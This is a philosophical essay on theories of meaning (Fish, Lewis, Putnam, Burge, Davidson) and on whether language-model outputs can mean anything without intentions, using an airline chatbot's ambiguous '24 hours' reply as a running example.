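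In *How to Recognize a Poem When You See One*, a lecture published in *Is There a Text in This Class?* (1980), Fish says that the students believed they were looking at a poem before they noticed any poetic features. Because they believed this, they looked for hidden connections, as their teachers had taught them to do with poems. Fish says that he has repeated the exercise at nine or ten universities with the same result, even when the participants knew that the names had been an assignment.

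The exercise shows that what people believe about the kind of text they are reading affects what they notice. It also weakens the argument that a poem must be unified because a critic has found so many connections in it, since she would probably have found as many in a list of names. But it doesn't show that the students' reading was correct, because the obvious description is that Fish misled them.

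Fish answers that the assignment is as much a product of interpretation as the poem. To see the names as an assignment, a person has to know what a class is and that students are supposed to work between classes. This is true, but two readings can both require training without being equally good. If a student in the first class had written an essay on the Virgin Mary instead of reading Levin or Thorne, Fish would presumably have told him he had misunderstood.

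The student who counted the letters was wrong, because in the names as Fish wrote them, S occurs three times, while A, E, O and N occur four times each. Even if letters exist only for people who have learned an alphabet, as Fish could say, those people don't decide how often S occurs. The name "Hayes" raises a similar problem, because if interpretive strategies alone determined the reading, no name should be harder to interpret than any other. Fish mentions this difficulty but sets it aside. He insists that his students could have interpreted any list, or even a blank board, which they would have read as the void before creation. They probably could have, but without the name "Jacobs" they would not have found a ladder.

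### Convention

The American philosopher David Lewis asked what makes it true that a population speaks one language and not another. He treated a language as an abstract pairing of sentences with meanings. In one pairing the word "gift" means a present, and in another it means poison. English speakers use the first and German speakers the second, and the sound gives no reason to prefer either.

Lewis's answer was convention, by which he meant a regularity that people keep to because they expect others to, although a different one would have served them as well. Driving on the left is an example. For language, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the regularity is one of truthfulness and trust. A speaker is truthful in a language if she utters a sentence only when she believes what it means in that language, and a hearer is trusting if he believes what the sentences he hears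 mean in it. Each person has a reason to behave this way because she expects the others to. A host in London who wants to warn her guests about a bottle of poison will not label it "Gift", the German word for poison, because she knows they would take it to mean a present.

The convention therefore sustains itself, and nobody has to have agreed to it. People would have needed a language to make such an agreement. They do lie and joke, but a convention can survive that, just as the convention of driving on the left survives when a few drivers break it.

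### Elms, beeches and arthritis

Lewis's account makes meaning depend on what a whole population does, but it seems to assume that each speaker knows what her words mean. Hilary Putnam argued that speakers often don't. His essay "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" appeared alongside one by Lewis in Gunderson's collection *Language, mind, and knowledge* (1975).

Putnam admits that he can't tell an elm from a beech, and that his concepts of the two are exactly the same. Yet when he uses the word "elm" it applies to elms and not to beeches, so if he points at a beech and calls it an elm, he has said something false. The difference comes from other people, whom he relies on to tell the trees apart, and not from anything in his own mind. He calls this the division of linguistic labour. Many people wear or sell gold rings, but only a few need to know how to test whether a ring is really gold. Putnam says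 that many words are like steamships, which need a crew, though philosophers have thought of words as tools like hammers, which one person can use.

A speaker who defers to others in this way uses a word to talk about whatever they use it to talk about. In the case of "elm", the experts and the trees themselves together determine which trees the word refers to. Someone who knows nothing about trees can therefore order an elm from a nursery and be entitled to complain if a beech arrives, though he may need someone else to point out the mistake. Some philosophers have applied the same argument to the words of language models.

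*The Significance of the Division of Linguistic Labor* contrasts Putnam with the British philosopher Gareth Evans, who accepted what the essay calls the principle of discrimination. Roughly, the principle is that a person can't think about something unless she can distinguish it from other things. By that standard, Putnam can pass on the word "elm" but doesn't fully have thoughts about elms. A defender of deference can reply that Putnam can distinguish elms as the trees that people around him call "elms". Evans might consider this insufficient. But Putnam can still say something false about elms and later discover his mistake, which is enough for an interpreter who wants to know what he said.

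Tyler Burge extended the argument from words to thoughts in "Individualism and the Mental" (1979). He imagines a patient who has had arthritis for years and knows a good deal about it, but tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. Arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, so he can't have it in his thigh. Burge then imagines the same man, with the same body and private experiences, in a community where people also use "arthritis" for some other pains, including this one. There his sentence would be true. Only the community has changed, so what the man says and believes must depend partly on the people around him. This view, like Putnam's, is a form of semantic externalism, on which the meaning of a person's words depends partly on the world and on other speakers.

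The natural objection is that the patient has a private concept that covers his thigh, so what he told the doctor was true in his own sense of the word. Burge replies that patients don't behave as if this were so. When the doctor corrects him, the man accepts that he was wrong and asks what is the matter with his thigh, rather than insisting that he was right in his own sense.

This patient is hard to fit into Lewis's account. Jackman, in *Convention and Language*, argues that Lewis requires speakers to be "conceptually autonomous", and that this requirement conflicts with what we ordinarily say about people who share a language. The patient never believed that he had an inflamed joint in his thigh. So in the doctor's language he seems to have uttered a sentence without believing what it means, but in a language where "arthritis" covers pains in the thigh he was truthful. By Lewis's test,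 he seems to speak a language of his own, even though he was trying to speak the doctor's. Jackman proposes changing Lewis's definition of convention rather than concluding that language has no conventions.

Deference would help the airline's customer with some replies but not with the one she received. If the chatbot had told her that codeshare flights were excluded, she could have accepted "codeshare" in the airline's sense and looked it up. But she knows what "24 hours" means as well as any expert, and she can't tell from the reply when the 24 hours start.

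### Which community counts?

A hundred travellers thought the 24 hours began with the reply, and a hundred travel agents might have thought they began with the booking. Interpreters don't always defer to experts such as the agents. In *Nix v. Hedden* (1893), the US Supreme Court had to decide whether tomatoes were vegetables, on which importers had to pay duty, or fruit, on which they didn't. Botanists count a tomato as a fruit, but the Court followed ordinary speech, in which it is a vegetable because people eat it with dinner rather than for dessert, so the importers had to pay. That seems right for a law about trade, just as the travellers seem the better guide to a reply meant for customers. But in both cases we choose one community because the text was addressed to it, and that reason can't come from how either community reads the text.

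Fish offers no neutral way to choose between two communities' readings. He says that each community will accuse the other of failing to see the true text, while each sees the text that its own strategies produce. He also claims, in *What Makes an Interpretation Acceptable?*, that he can explain disagreement and his opponents can't. He argues that if a text had one determinate meaning, that meaning would be obvious, and disagreement could only be a kind of theological error. This argument assumes that a determinate meaning must be obvious, which it need not be.

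### Can a whole community be wrong?

In Putnam's theory, a whole community can be wrong about what its words apply to. He imagines a planet called Twin Earth, which is just like ours except that the liquid in its lakes, which people there call "water", is XYZ, a compound that looks and tastes like H₂O. In 1750, before modern chemistry, nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. Putnam argues that even then our word "water" applied only to H₂O, because people used it for whatever was the same liquid as the stuff in their own lakes. If a bottle of XYZ had reached London in 1750, everyone there would have mistakenly called it water.

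This works because speakers let the meaning of "water" depend partly on what the substance actually is. The meaning of "within 24 hours" doesn't depend on a hidden fact of that kind, so the travellers can't all be wrong about it in the same way. They could be wrong only if something besides their practice determines what the reply means.

A strict communal theory holds that only the community's reading determines what a text means, which can have strange consequences. If all of Defoe's readers had missed the irony in his pamphlet, it would have been a sincere attack on the Dissenters until somebody noticed the irony, and a parody after that. A defender might answer that readers at the time knew how to detect irony and would have detected it here if they had applied their own methods properly. This is a sensible answer, but it appeals to how readers should have understood the pamphlet, not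 how they did, and a textualist or a hypothetical intentionalist could say the same.

Fish has trouble with this himself. In 1791 Thomas Warton, an editor of Milton, added quotation marks to a sonnet. He admitted he had no authority for them but thought them "absolutely necessary" to the sense. Fish complains that Warton had no warrant for the change. Later in the same essay, Fish concedes that by his own principles he can't claim to have described what really happens when people read, because his description is also an interpretation. So he can't say that Warton was wrong, only that his own community reads the sonnet differently.

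### Is there a text to disagree about?

Fish says that if two readers approach Milton's *Lycidas* with different strategies, one may rightly complain that the other isn't reading the same poem, because each has made his own. This makes it hard to see what they disagree about. Fish replies that communities are stable enough for their members to argue in a principled way. But two people can hold stable opinions without contradicting each other if those opinions are about different poems.

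He has a better reply when the readers belong to the same community. Woodhouse and Bush had similar training and consulted the same dictionaries, so even by Fish's account they shared a text and could disagree about "spare". Most academic disagreements are probably of this kind. The difficulty remains for disagreements between communities, such as when one critic reads *Lycidas* as a pastoral elegy and another reads it as an expression of unconscious fantasies.

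Fish's explanation of agreement has a deeper problem. He refuses to explain agreement by pointing to the text, because the text is a product of interpretation. But he also says that nobody can prove that two readers belong to the same community, since any evidence would need interpreting too, and that the only sign of membership is a "nod of recognition". If depending on interpretation disqualifies the text as an explanation, it should disqualify the community as well. A defender can reply that people may share a training without being able to prove it, and that the students in Buffalo really had spent weeks on religious poetry. This explains their agreement well, but it treats their training as an ordinary fact, and Fish then has no reason to deny that the names on the blackboard were an ordinary fact too.

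These objections don't undermine the more modest claim that a community's training affects what its members notice, and that its conventions determine what counts as a letter, a line or a raised hand. Readers who share this training and these conventions can still make mistakes, and sometimes they all make the same one.

### Davidson's objection

In Sheridan's play *The Rivals*, Mrs Malaprop boasts of her "nice derangement of epitaphs". She means a nice arrangement of epithets, and audiences understand her at once, although no convention of English gives the words that sense. Davidson, in *A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs* (1986), argues that such cases undermine the idea that people understand each other through conventions they have learned.

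Donald Davidson uses "first meaning" for roughly what a speaker's words literally mean on a particular occasion. He identifies it by the order of the speaker's intentions. When Diogenes asked Alexander the Great to stop blocking the sun, he wanted Alexander to understand that he should stand aside. He wanted this to get Alexander to move, and perhaps wanted that to leave a good story to posterity. The first meaning is what Alexander had to understand before the rest could happen.

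Philosophers commonly assumed that first meanings are systematic, so that a hearer can work out a new sentence from its words and structure. They also assumed that speaker and hearer share the system, and that they learned it in advance as a set of conventions. Davidson thinks the first two assumptions can survive in an unusual form, but the third cannot.

Davidson's argument depends on a distinction between a prior theory and a passing theory. A theory here is a description of how someone would interpret any sentence a given speaker might utter. Davidson doesn't claim that people have such a theory consciously in mind. A hearer's prior theory is how she is prepared to interpret the speaker before he speaks, and her passing theory is how she actually interprets him. The speaker's prior theory is what he believes the hearer's prior theory to be, and his passing theory is the one he intends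 her to use.

| | What "epitaphs" means in the prior theory | What it means in the passing theory |
|---|---|---|
| Mrs Malaprop | Epithets | Epithets |
| A hearer who doesn't know her habits but understands her | Inscriptions on tombs | Epithets |

Mrs Malaprop succeeds only if she and her hearer end up with the same passing theory. Neither of them learned that theory in advance as a language, and it may work for only one sentence. They came to the conversation with different prior theories. Davidson concludes that people understand each other by sharing something they did not learn beforehand, and that their prior theories need not match. He therefore claims that "there is no such thing as a language", at least if a language is what many philosophers and linguists have supposed. People reach passing theories by "wit, luck, and wisdom", as scientists reach new theories, and nobody can reduce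 the process to rules.

Davidson argues that a more basic shared framework, such as the main rules of grammar and a core vocabulary, would be too general to tell anyone what "epitaphs" means when Mrs Malaprop says it. He adds that even this framework may differ from one speaker to another, and cites evidence that speakers of the same dialect follow different rules when they form the plurals of unfamiliar words. He thinks malapropisms are not a special case, since people have to adjust their theories whenever they hear a new name or nickname.

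On Davidson's view, a speaker can give a word a new meaning, but only if he has good reason to think that his hearers can work it out. Davidson is therefore not defending Humpty Dumpty, who had no such reason when he said "glory" to Alice and claimed to mean "a nice knockdown argument". When a critic accused the philosopher Keith Donnellan of sharing Humpty Dumpty's theory, Donnellan remarked that if he ended his reply with "There's glory for you", readers would know exactly what he meant. They could work it out because they had just been reading about Humpty Dumpty.

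### In defence of convention

A conventionalist can say that Mrs Malaprop's words meant what the dictionary says and that she meant something else by them. Ernest Lepore and Matthew Stone defend convention against Davidson along these lines in "Convention before Communication" (2017). On their account, the hearer notices that the sentence makes no sense and works out which word she was trying to use. This explains the joke, which depends on "epitaphs" still meaning inscriptions on tombs. Davidson thinks the humour is incidental, because a malapropism needn't be funny. But he also says that the absurdity of the standard meaning alerts the hearer that something is wrong, so the hearer has to know the standard meaning before rejecting it.

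Mrs Malaprop also resembles Burge's patient. She uses "epitaphs" because she thinks educated people use it, and she wants to speak as they do. If someone corrected her, she would be embarrassed and would not think to defend her own sense of the word. Davidson grants that she is wrong about what a good dictionary would say, but he finds such mistakes philosophically uninteresting. They are still likely to matter a great deal to someone whose rights depend on the wording of a contract.

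Lewis's account also doesn't require people to follow a convention every time. If a driver swerves on to the wrong side of the road to avoid a child and the other drivers easily adjust, they can still have a convention about where to drive. Davidson has a strong case against the view that conventions are enough for understanding, but a much weaker one against the claim that people normally rely on them. He calls it "an enormous convenience" that so many people speak in similar ways. Mrs Malaprop depended on this similarity, since listeners who knew only Finnish could not have worked out that she meant "epithets" by "epitaphs", however clever they were.

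Davidson's account works best for conversation, where the hearer can watch the speaker's face, remember what she said last week and ask her what she meant. He accepts that when we order coffee or direct a taxi driver, we may know so little about the other person that we can only expect the standard interpretation. The writer of a public notice is in that position with thousands of strangers, and has to depend on what they learned before they read it. The airline's customer came to the chatbot's reply with a prior theory formed from train travel, and nothing in the reply prompted her to revise it. Davidson's account also requires a speaker who intends her to use one passing theory rather than another, and it is doubtful whether the airline's reply had such a speaker.

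## Can an output mean something if nobody meant it?

No one composed the airline's reply, so perhaps no one meant anything by it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, conclude that such a reply has no meaning at all. They argue from two premises:

1. Words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, along with other attitudes such as beliefs about what the words mean.
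2. Language models don't have these intentions and attitudes.

It follows that the outputs of language models have no literal meaning. If so, the customer with the Saturday flight didn't misread the reply, because it had no meaning for her to get wrong.

Knapp and Michaels said much the same about a poem that waves had left in the sand by accident. But they identified a text's meaning with its author's intention, whereas Hattiangadi and Schoubye claim only that intentions are necessary, and agree that nobody can make a word mean whatever they like.

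### Bats and boots

Sita says, "A bat is stuck in the window." She thinks it is a small flying mammal, but everyone else in the room can see that it is a cricket bat and naturally takes her to be talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said was false. If so, her intention determined which kind of bat her sentence was about, even though her listeners had good reason to think she meant the other kind.

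A speaker's intentions also seem to settle what a sentence leaves open. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman may be wearing the glasses, and either may own them. If Malik is five and measures 130 cm, "Malik is quite tall" is true compared with other five-year-olds and false compared with people in general. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that when a model produces such a sentence, there is no fact about what the sentence expresses. The airline's reply similarly leaves open when the 24 hours start.

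But a sentence with a gap may still mean something. All four readings of the sentence about the glasses imply that somebody was wearing red glasses, so a conventionalist can say that the sentence means at least that, whoever produced it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye therefore need an argument that also covers unambiguous words.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye start from the claim that marks and sounds mean nothing in themselves. Infinitely many possible languages would each give the same string a different meaning. Conventions determine which language a community uses, but communities differ. In Canada a boot is something to wear, while in Britain it can also be the luggage space at the back of a car. If Sita says, "There is something in the boot", her intention determines which variety of English she is speaking. She can't choose freely, since among Canadians in Toronto she has no reason to expect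 anyone to think of a car. But she does have to adopt some set of conventions, and they think this is true of every word anyone uses.

This is the weakest step in the argument. The example shows that something must connect a string of letters with a particular language, but an intention may not be the only thing that can. A chatbot on a British airline's website answers questions from people who write in English, and it learned its words from English text. These facts might connect its reply with English even if it intends nothing. Most replies to Hattiangadi and Schoubye are attempts to explain how.

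### What a model might lack

Small children speak without thinking about conventions, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye require only implicit attitudes, which people show in what they do even if they can't put them into words. Sita's implicit intention to talk about the animal consists in her speaking because of a thought that involves her concept of it.

They argue that nothing like this happens in a model. Software first divides the text into tokens based on how common letter sequences are, not whether they carry meaning. The model then works with numbers, and the same kind of system can process protein sequences or brain scans. If someone asked Sita the way from Jackson Heights to New York University, she would remember something about the F train and want to pass it on, whereas a model calculates which tokens are likely to come next.

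One of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's reasons is out of date. They say that a model represents "bat" by the same vector, or list of numbers, whether the word refers to an animal or to sports equipment. That is true of older systems and of the first step in current ones. But Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, explains that current models then adjust each word's vector to fit the words around it, so "bank" gets different vectors in texts about rivers and texts about loans. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, cite experiments in which models did separate the senses of words. A model could do this merely because it improves prediction, without having any thoughts about bats, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye can't claim that nothing inside the model distinguishes the two senses.

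### Pretending that somebody wrote it

If outputs are meaningless, it is puzzling that people learn so much from them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye adapt an example from Putnam, in which an ant crawling across sand happens to leave a trail that looks like "A bat is stuck in the window". A reader can read the trail only by pretending that a competent speaker of English wrote it. They call what the reader finds "ersatz meaning".

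Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it answers, "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly." The reader takes "bat" to refer to the animal, because otherwise the answer would be irrelevant and obviously false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye recommend whichever pretence about the output's meaning is most likely to give the reader true beliefs. A reader who took "bat" to mean a cricket bat would have chosen a bad pretence but, strictly speaking, would not have misunderstood anything.

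Stone and Stojnić think critics of chatbots need more than this. A critic who complains that a chatbot made up a quotation, as ChatGPT did in a conversation with the writer Amanda Guinzburg, is saying that some of the chatbot's sentences were false. But a meaningless sentence can't be false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that the sentence is false under the natural pretence, and that this is enough to explain why it misleads people. That seems right, but it makes their position less radical than their paper's title suggests.

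### Meaning as a low bar

Stone and Stojnić set out three claims that can't all be true:

- Chatbots' outputs are meaningful.
- An output is meaningful only if the chatbot has communicative intentions.
- Chatbots have no communicative intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that outputs are meaningful, while Stone and Stojnić deny that meaning depends on communicative intentions, even when the speaker is a person.

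Stone and Stojnić draw their evidence from research on how people speak. The idea a speaker wants to express activates an item in her mental dictionary, and the activation spreads to related items. She selects the most active item, and further processes supply its grammar and sound. Speakers don't consciously control this selection, and sometimes they select the wrong word. Suppose a quiz contestant wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "Rats belong to the family Felidae." He has said something false and loses the point, although he never intended to use the word "rats". They conclude that the item he selected determined which word he used, and that the word had its usual meaning by convention.

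Stone and Stojnić hold that a word's history makes it the word it is. The "racket" in tennis goes back through French to an Arabic word for the palm of the hand, while the "racket" that neighbours complain about began in English as an imitation of noise. During training, a model learns different vectors for "racket" depending on whether words like "serve" or words like "din" appear nearby. When the model later produces the word, it uses one of these learned patterns, whose history runs back through the training text to one of the two origins. Stone and Stojnić compare the model to a chess program, whose moves are real chess moves although the program doesn't intend to follow the rules.

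They describe meaning as a low bar, since a meaningful sentence may still be false or manipulative. They do not claim that the chatbot itself means anything by the sentence.

The slip in Stone and Stojnić's quiz example doesn't show that a word could have a meaning without any intentions behind it. The contestant didn't intend to say "rats", but he did intend to speak English and to make a claim about animals. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could say that these intentions made the conventions of English apply to his words. Another of Stone and Stojnić's examples has the same weakness. A doctor means to remind his child about a test, but sends the message "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to a nurse, who tests a patient at four. The nurse can fairly say that she followed his instructions, but the doctor did mean something when he wrote the message. The two cases show only that a word can have its usual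 meaning without an intention to use that word or to say that thing to that person.

Stone and Stojnić also have to explain how a model's sentences get the parts of their meaning that depend on context. They argue that rules of language, not intentions, determine what pronouns refer to. One of their examples is "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." People hear "her" as a mistaken reference to Reagan, even if the speaker explains that he meant Thatcher. If his intention determined the reference, his explanation should make the sentence sound right.

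This is good evidence that rules limit what a pronoun can refer to, but the rules may leave more than one possibility. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", the pronoun refers to Phil if Liz was reacting to the tickling, and to Stanley if the sentence compares two things that happened to him. The rules connect each reading with a different structure, but something still has to select the structure. With a human speaker, it is natural to say that her intention does. Stone and Stojnić could appeal to the processes that produced the sentence, as they do for "racket", but those processes may not have determined either reading. It is also not obvious that any rule of English determines when the airline's 24 hours begin.

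### Borrowing words from a community

Putnam could refer to elms without being able to recognise one, because he relied on other people's use of the word. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen apply this externalist idea to language models. In their example, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye retell it, Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and she knows nothing else about him. When she repeats the claim to her teacher, she says something false about Peano, since Gödel proved the theorem. She can refer to Peano because she got his name from people who used it for him.

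Mandelkern and Linzen think a model can use words to refer to things. They argue that the words in the training text come with "particular histories of meaningful use", and that these histories determine what the words refer to when the model uses them. This is their reply to critics, who often object that a model encounters only the forms of words and that a form alone could refer to anything.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that borrowing a name also takes an intention. They cite Saul Kripke, one of the founders of externalism, who said that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to her pet aardvark is not referring to the emperor. To refer to him, she has to intend to use the name as others do. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that this intention would have to be very slight, perhaps no more than a general intention to belong to a linguistic community, and that nobody has shown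 that models can't have it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a general intention would not settle whether "bat" means the animal or the sports equipment. The objection is fair for ambiguous words, but it doesn't show that a model's use of "Peano" fails to refer.

In "Babbling Stochastic Parrots?" (2025), the philosopher Steffen Koch tries to explain how a model's names could refer to people without the model intending it. He accepts Kripke's picture of a chain in which each speaker takes a name from an earlier one and keeps using it for the same person. Human speakers maintain the chain by intending to. Koch argues that a model's design can maintain it instead, because developers build models to apply words as the training texts do.

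*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* objects that a model uses those texts only as data about which words follow which, not as sentences about anyone, much as someone might count how often "and" occurs in books of philosophy without caring what the books say. The comparison is misleading because a model predicting what follows "Tom Jones" will do better if it can separate the singer from the hero of Fielding's novel, whereas someone counting "and" can ignore the subject of the book. The essay also relies on ChatGPT's descriptions of how it works, which are weak evidence because, by ChatGPT's own account, they repeat published explanations.

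Names with many bearers remain a difficulty for externalists. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever proposed that a system's word can refer to the main source of the information the system associates with that word. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a model might then refer to a famous boxer whenever it used the name "Muhammad", even when it was telling a customer named Muhammad his credit score. Current models may distinguish the two men because they adjust their vectors to context, but an externalist still has to explain why that adjustment makes the name refer to the customer.

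### Photocopiers, libraries and new names

A photocopy of a page about Shakespeare is about Shakespeare, even if the wind blew the page into a faulty machine that copied it by accident. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), Lederman and Mahowald ask whether a model's output could have this kind of derivative meaning, inherited from what people have written. A library passes on the contents of its books without having beliefs or intentions, and perhaps a model works the same way.

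But models produce sentences that nobody has written before. To show that these could also inherit a meaning, Lederman and Mahowald start with much simpler programs. One program picks single words at random from its training text. Each word keeps its meaning, but if the program produces "Shakespeare was born in 1564", they think the sentence as a whole means nothing, because the words came together by accident. Another program takes a sentence written by a person and changes the name. If it produces "Plato was born in 1564", the result is false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the sentence's structure.

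Lederman and Mahowald call a sentence intelligible if somebody could understand it by following the conventions of the language. They think language models reliably preserve the intelligibility of their training text. Their rough test is that a model trained on intelligible text produces intelligible text, but would produce gibberish if it had been trained on gibberish.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye propose a different test, in which imaginary people have a language with the same sentences as English, in the same patterns, but with very different meanings. A model that learned from their writing would end up with exactly the same numbers inside it as a model that learned from ours. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that models respond to statistical patterns, not intelligibility. But a photocopier would also treat the two languages alike, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies are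 meaningful. If copies of those people's books mean what the books mean in their language, the same could be true of the model's outputs. A better objection from Hattiangadi and Schoubye is that a photocopier, unlike a model, preserves a whole text.

Names that a model invents are harder to explain as copies. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to describe a historical figure of its choice under an invented name. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the eighteenth century, helped lead the French Revolution, served on the committee that oversaw the Terror and was executed. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but it can't have inherited that reference, because nobody in the training text had used it for him.

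Lederman and Mahowald consider other places where human intentions might enter and find a problem with each. The intentions of the people who rated the model's answers can't be essential, because models trained without such ratings also produce text that seems meaningful. The user's intentions can't be essential either, because the name would apparently still refer to Robespierre if a random process had generated the same request. Readers could supply the reference, but this suggestion might attribute reference too widely. If a species of frog evolved a croak that sounded like "rain" and used it only on nights before wet days, listeners could learn about the weather from it, but the croak would not be an English word.

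The problem disappears if the model has intentions, and Lederman and Mahowald describe a theory on which it might. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if its behaviour is well explained by supposing that it does. A good explanation is accurate, covers many situations and is easy to use. Saying that an apple wants to fall doesn't help anyone predict when it will. But if someone tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history, the easiest way to predict its answers about Lu is to suppose that it believes this and knows what such professors do. Calculating its answers from the model's billions of numbers would be more accurate but impractical. Interpretationists don't require consciousness, so they can say that a model has intentions without saying that it feels anything.

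Stone and Stojnić explain the new name without appealing to intentions. If a friend playing the same game had Paul Barras in mind but got the facts wrong and described Robespierre, they think his text would still be about Robespierre. I am not sure most people would agree, since it seems just as natural to say that the friend gave a false description of Barras. Lederman and Mahowald also have some sympathy for the simpler answer that models' ordinary words have derivative meaning but their invented names don't refer. Grindrod's version of externalism implies a similar limit, since it lets models use existing names but not start new naming practices. This limit weakens the library comparison only slightly, since most of what chatbots write contains no invented names.

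### What the designers intended

*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* proposes that a model's outputs get their meaning from its designers' purposes. Its author and his son are both called Samuel, and both receive automatic emails from the same bank. "Samuel" in each email refers to one of them, although no employee had either man in mind, because the bank set up its system to write to particular customers. Likewise, a thermostat that displays 70.3 degrees reports the temperature because somebody built it to do so. On this view, ChatGPT's sentences are true or false because its designers built it to give true and relevant answers.

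Lederman and Mahowald doubt that designers' purposes can matter so much. If one team built a model to measure how probable sentences are, and another built an identical model as a chatbot, it would be odd if only the chatbot produced meaningful text. Stone and Stojnić point out that engineers designed older systems, such as programs that write weather reports, to put particular data into words, whereas nobody chose what a chatbot should say or which words should express it.

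A system's purpose also can't determine what a sentence says when the system fails to achieve that purpose. The airline presumably installed its chatbot to state its rules correctly. If that purpose fixed the meaning of every reply, "within 24 hours" would mean 24 hours from booking, as would any other wording, and the chatbot could never misstate the rule. The purpose may explain why customers can treat a reply as information about the airline's rules, but something else must determine what the reply says.

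### Changing the theory to fit the machine

Cappelen and Dever think philosophers are wrong to build theories around human speakers and then complain that machines don't fit them. In 2021 they argued that an output's meaning could depend on causal connections with the world, even if the system has no attitudes. In *Going Whole Hog* (2025) they went further and claimed that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent that makes assertions and has beliefs and desires. They therefore reject the claim that chatbots lack communicative intentions and hope to develop accounts of mind and language that cover both people and machines.

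Stone and Stojnić agree that theories of meaning assume too much about human minds, but they object that Cappelen and Dever don't explain what it would be for ChatGPT to have an intention. Without that explanation, it is hard to tell whether Cappelen and Dever have discovered something about ChatGPT or extended the word "intention" to cover it, whereas interpretationists at least offer a test for whether something has intentions.

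### Novels without authors

Much of this debate concerns short factual sentences. Vlaad's *Texts Without Authors* is about literature, where a work can mean more than its sentences do. *Animal Farm* describes some animals on a farm, but it is also an allegory of a political struggle. Vlaad asks which of six theories could explain how AI-written literature has a meaning of this kind. (In the table, the names of the theories follow the usage above, which differs from hers for some forms of intentionalism.)

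| Theory | What fixes the meaning | Vlaad's verdict on AI-written works |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute intentionalism | The author's intention, whatever the words | Fails, because there is no author |
| Extreme intentionalism | The author's intention if it fits the words, and otherwise nothing | Fails, because the works would be meaningless |
| Modest intentionalism | The author's intention if it fits the words, and otherwise convention | Adds nothing, because convention would always decide |
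| Hypothetical intentionalism about the actual author | An informed audience's best hypothesis about what the real author intended | Fails, because there is no real author to form a hypothesis about |
| Conventionalism | The conventions of language, perhaps with context | Works for sentences but misses what a whole work is about |
| Hypothetical intentionalism about a postulated author | An informed audience's best hypothesis about what an ideal, imagined author would have intended | The best of the six |

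Vlaad's argument against conventionalism rests on two works. Caroline Bergvall's *Via* prints the opening lines of Dante's *Inferno* in Italian, followed by 47 English translations. Readers can see that the work is about translation by comparing the versions, though they couldn't learn this from any single line. Stephen Marche's *Death of an Author*, a detective story he produced largely with ChatGPT and similar systems, is about AI and literature, and the way he made it is part of its point. Vlaad thinks readers can explain these meanings by imagining an author who arranged the whole work, but not by applying conventions to its sentences.

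Somebody did arrange these works, though. Bergvall chose the translations and put them side by side, and Marche decided to have software write a story about software. Vlaad calls people in this role curators, not authors, because they didn't write the words. But the meanings she describes come from the curators' arrangements and projects, so an actual intentionalist can explain them. A conventionalist could also appeal to literary conventions, such as the practice of comparing texts that an anthology prints together. Vlaad would have a stronger case if informed readers still agreed on the theme of a story that a model had generated and nobody had selected or arranged.

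She rules out actual authors because she assumes, relying on John Searle and Ned Block, that models have no intentions. In 1980, Searle imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for symbols he doesn't understand. In 1981, Block imagined a machine that converses by looking up its replies in an enormous list. These examples suggest that sensible replies aren't proof of understanding, but they don't show that language models, which don't work from a stored list of replies, have no intentions.

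Stone and Stojnić give better reasons for doubt. Developers train chatbots to produce text that a typical rater would score highly, and a chatbot can do this without wanting to convey any particular claim to the current user. An intention also commits a person to a course of action, and it is unclear whether anything in a chatbot does this. Stone and Stojnić add that it is even harder to attribute intentions to newer systems, which use retrieved documents and reasoning steps, because it is less clear how their words are selected. An interpretationist might conclude the opposite, because attributing beliefs and intentions to a system is more useful for predicting it when its mechanism is harder to follow. Vlaad's assumption is therefore reasonable but not secure. If it turned out to be false, actual intentionalism would be a candidate again, at least for works that a model had planned.

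### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

Some of these disagreements are mostly about the word "meaning", and no experiment on a model could show who is using it correctly. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree with Stone and Stojnić that chatbots have no communicative intentions, and both pairs would tell a reader to take "bat" as an animal in an answer about flying mammals, but one pair calls this meaning and the other calls it ersatz meaning. Cappelen and Dever's principle of choosing the interpretation that gives readers the most knowledge is also close to the one Hattiangadi and Schoubye recommend. But Cappelen and Dever use it to say what an output really means, while Hattiangadi and Schoubye use it to choose a helpful pretence.

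Whether models have intentions is partly an empirical question. Under Hattiangadi and Schoubye's definition, an internal state that represents the animal and explains why the model wrote "bat" would be evidence of an implicit intention. Researchers could look for a state that also leads the model to write the German word for the animal, and check whether altering it changes what the model says about bats in both languages. If they found one, Hattiangadi and Schoubye would still want to know what makes the state represent bats rather than just patterns among words, but they could no longer say that the model only predicts tokens. Interpretationists, for their part, should change their minds if models contradicted themselves so often that attributing beliefs to them didn't help predict their outputs.

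Stone and Stojnić would have to give up part of their theory if models turned out not to select between the senses of words like "racket", or if people readily accepted "her" as referring to Thatcher once they knew what the speaker had meant. Koch's account would be in doubt if models regularly attached facts about one Muhammad to another, because their design would then be failing to keep the chains of reference separate.

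## Should a reasoning trace be read as prose or as a working state?

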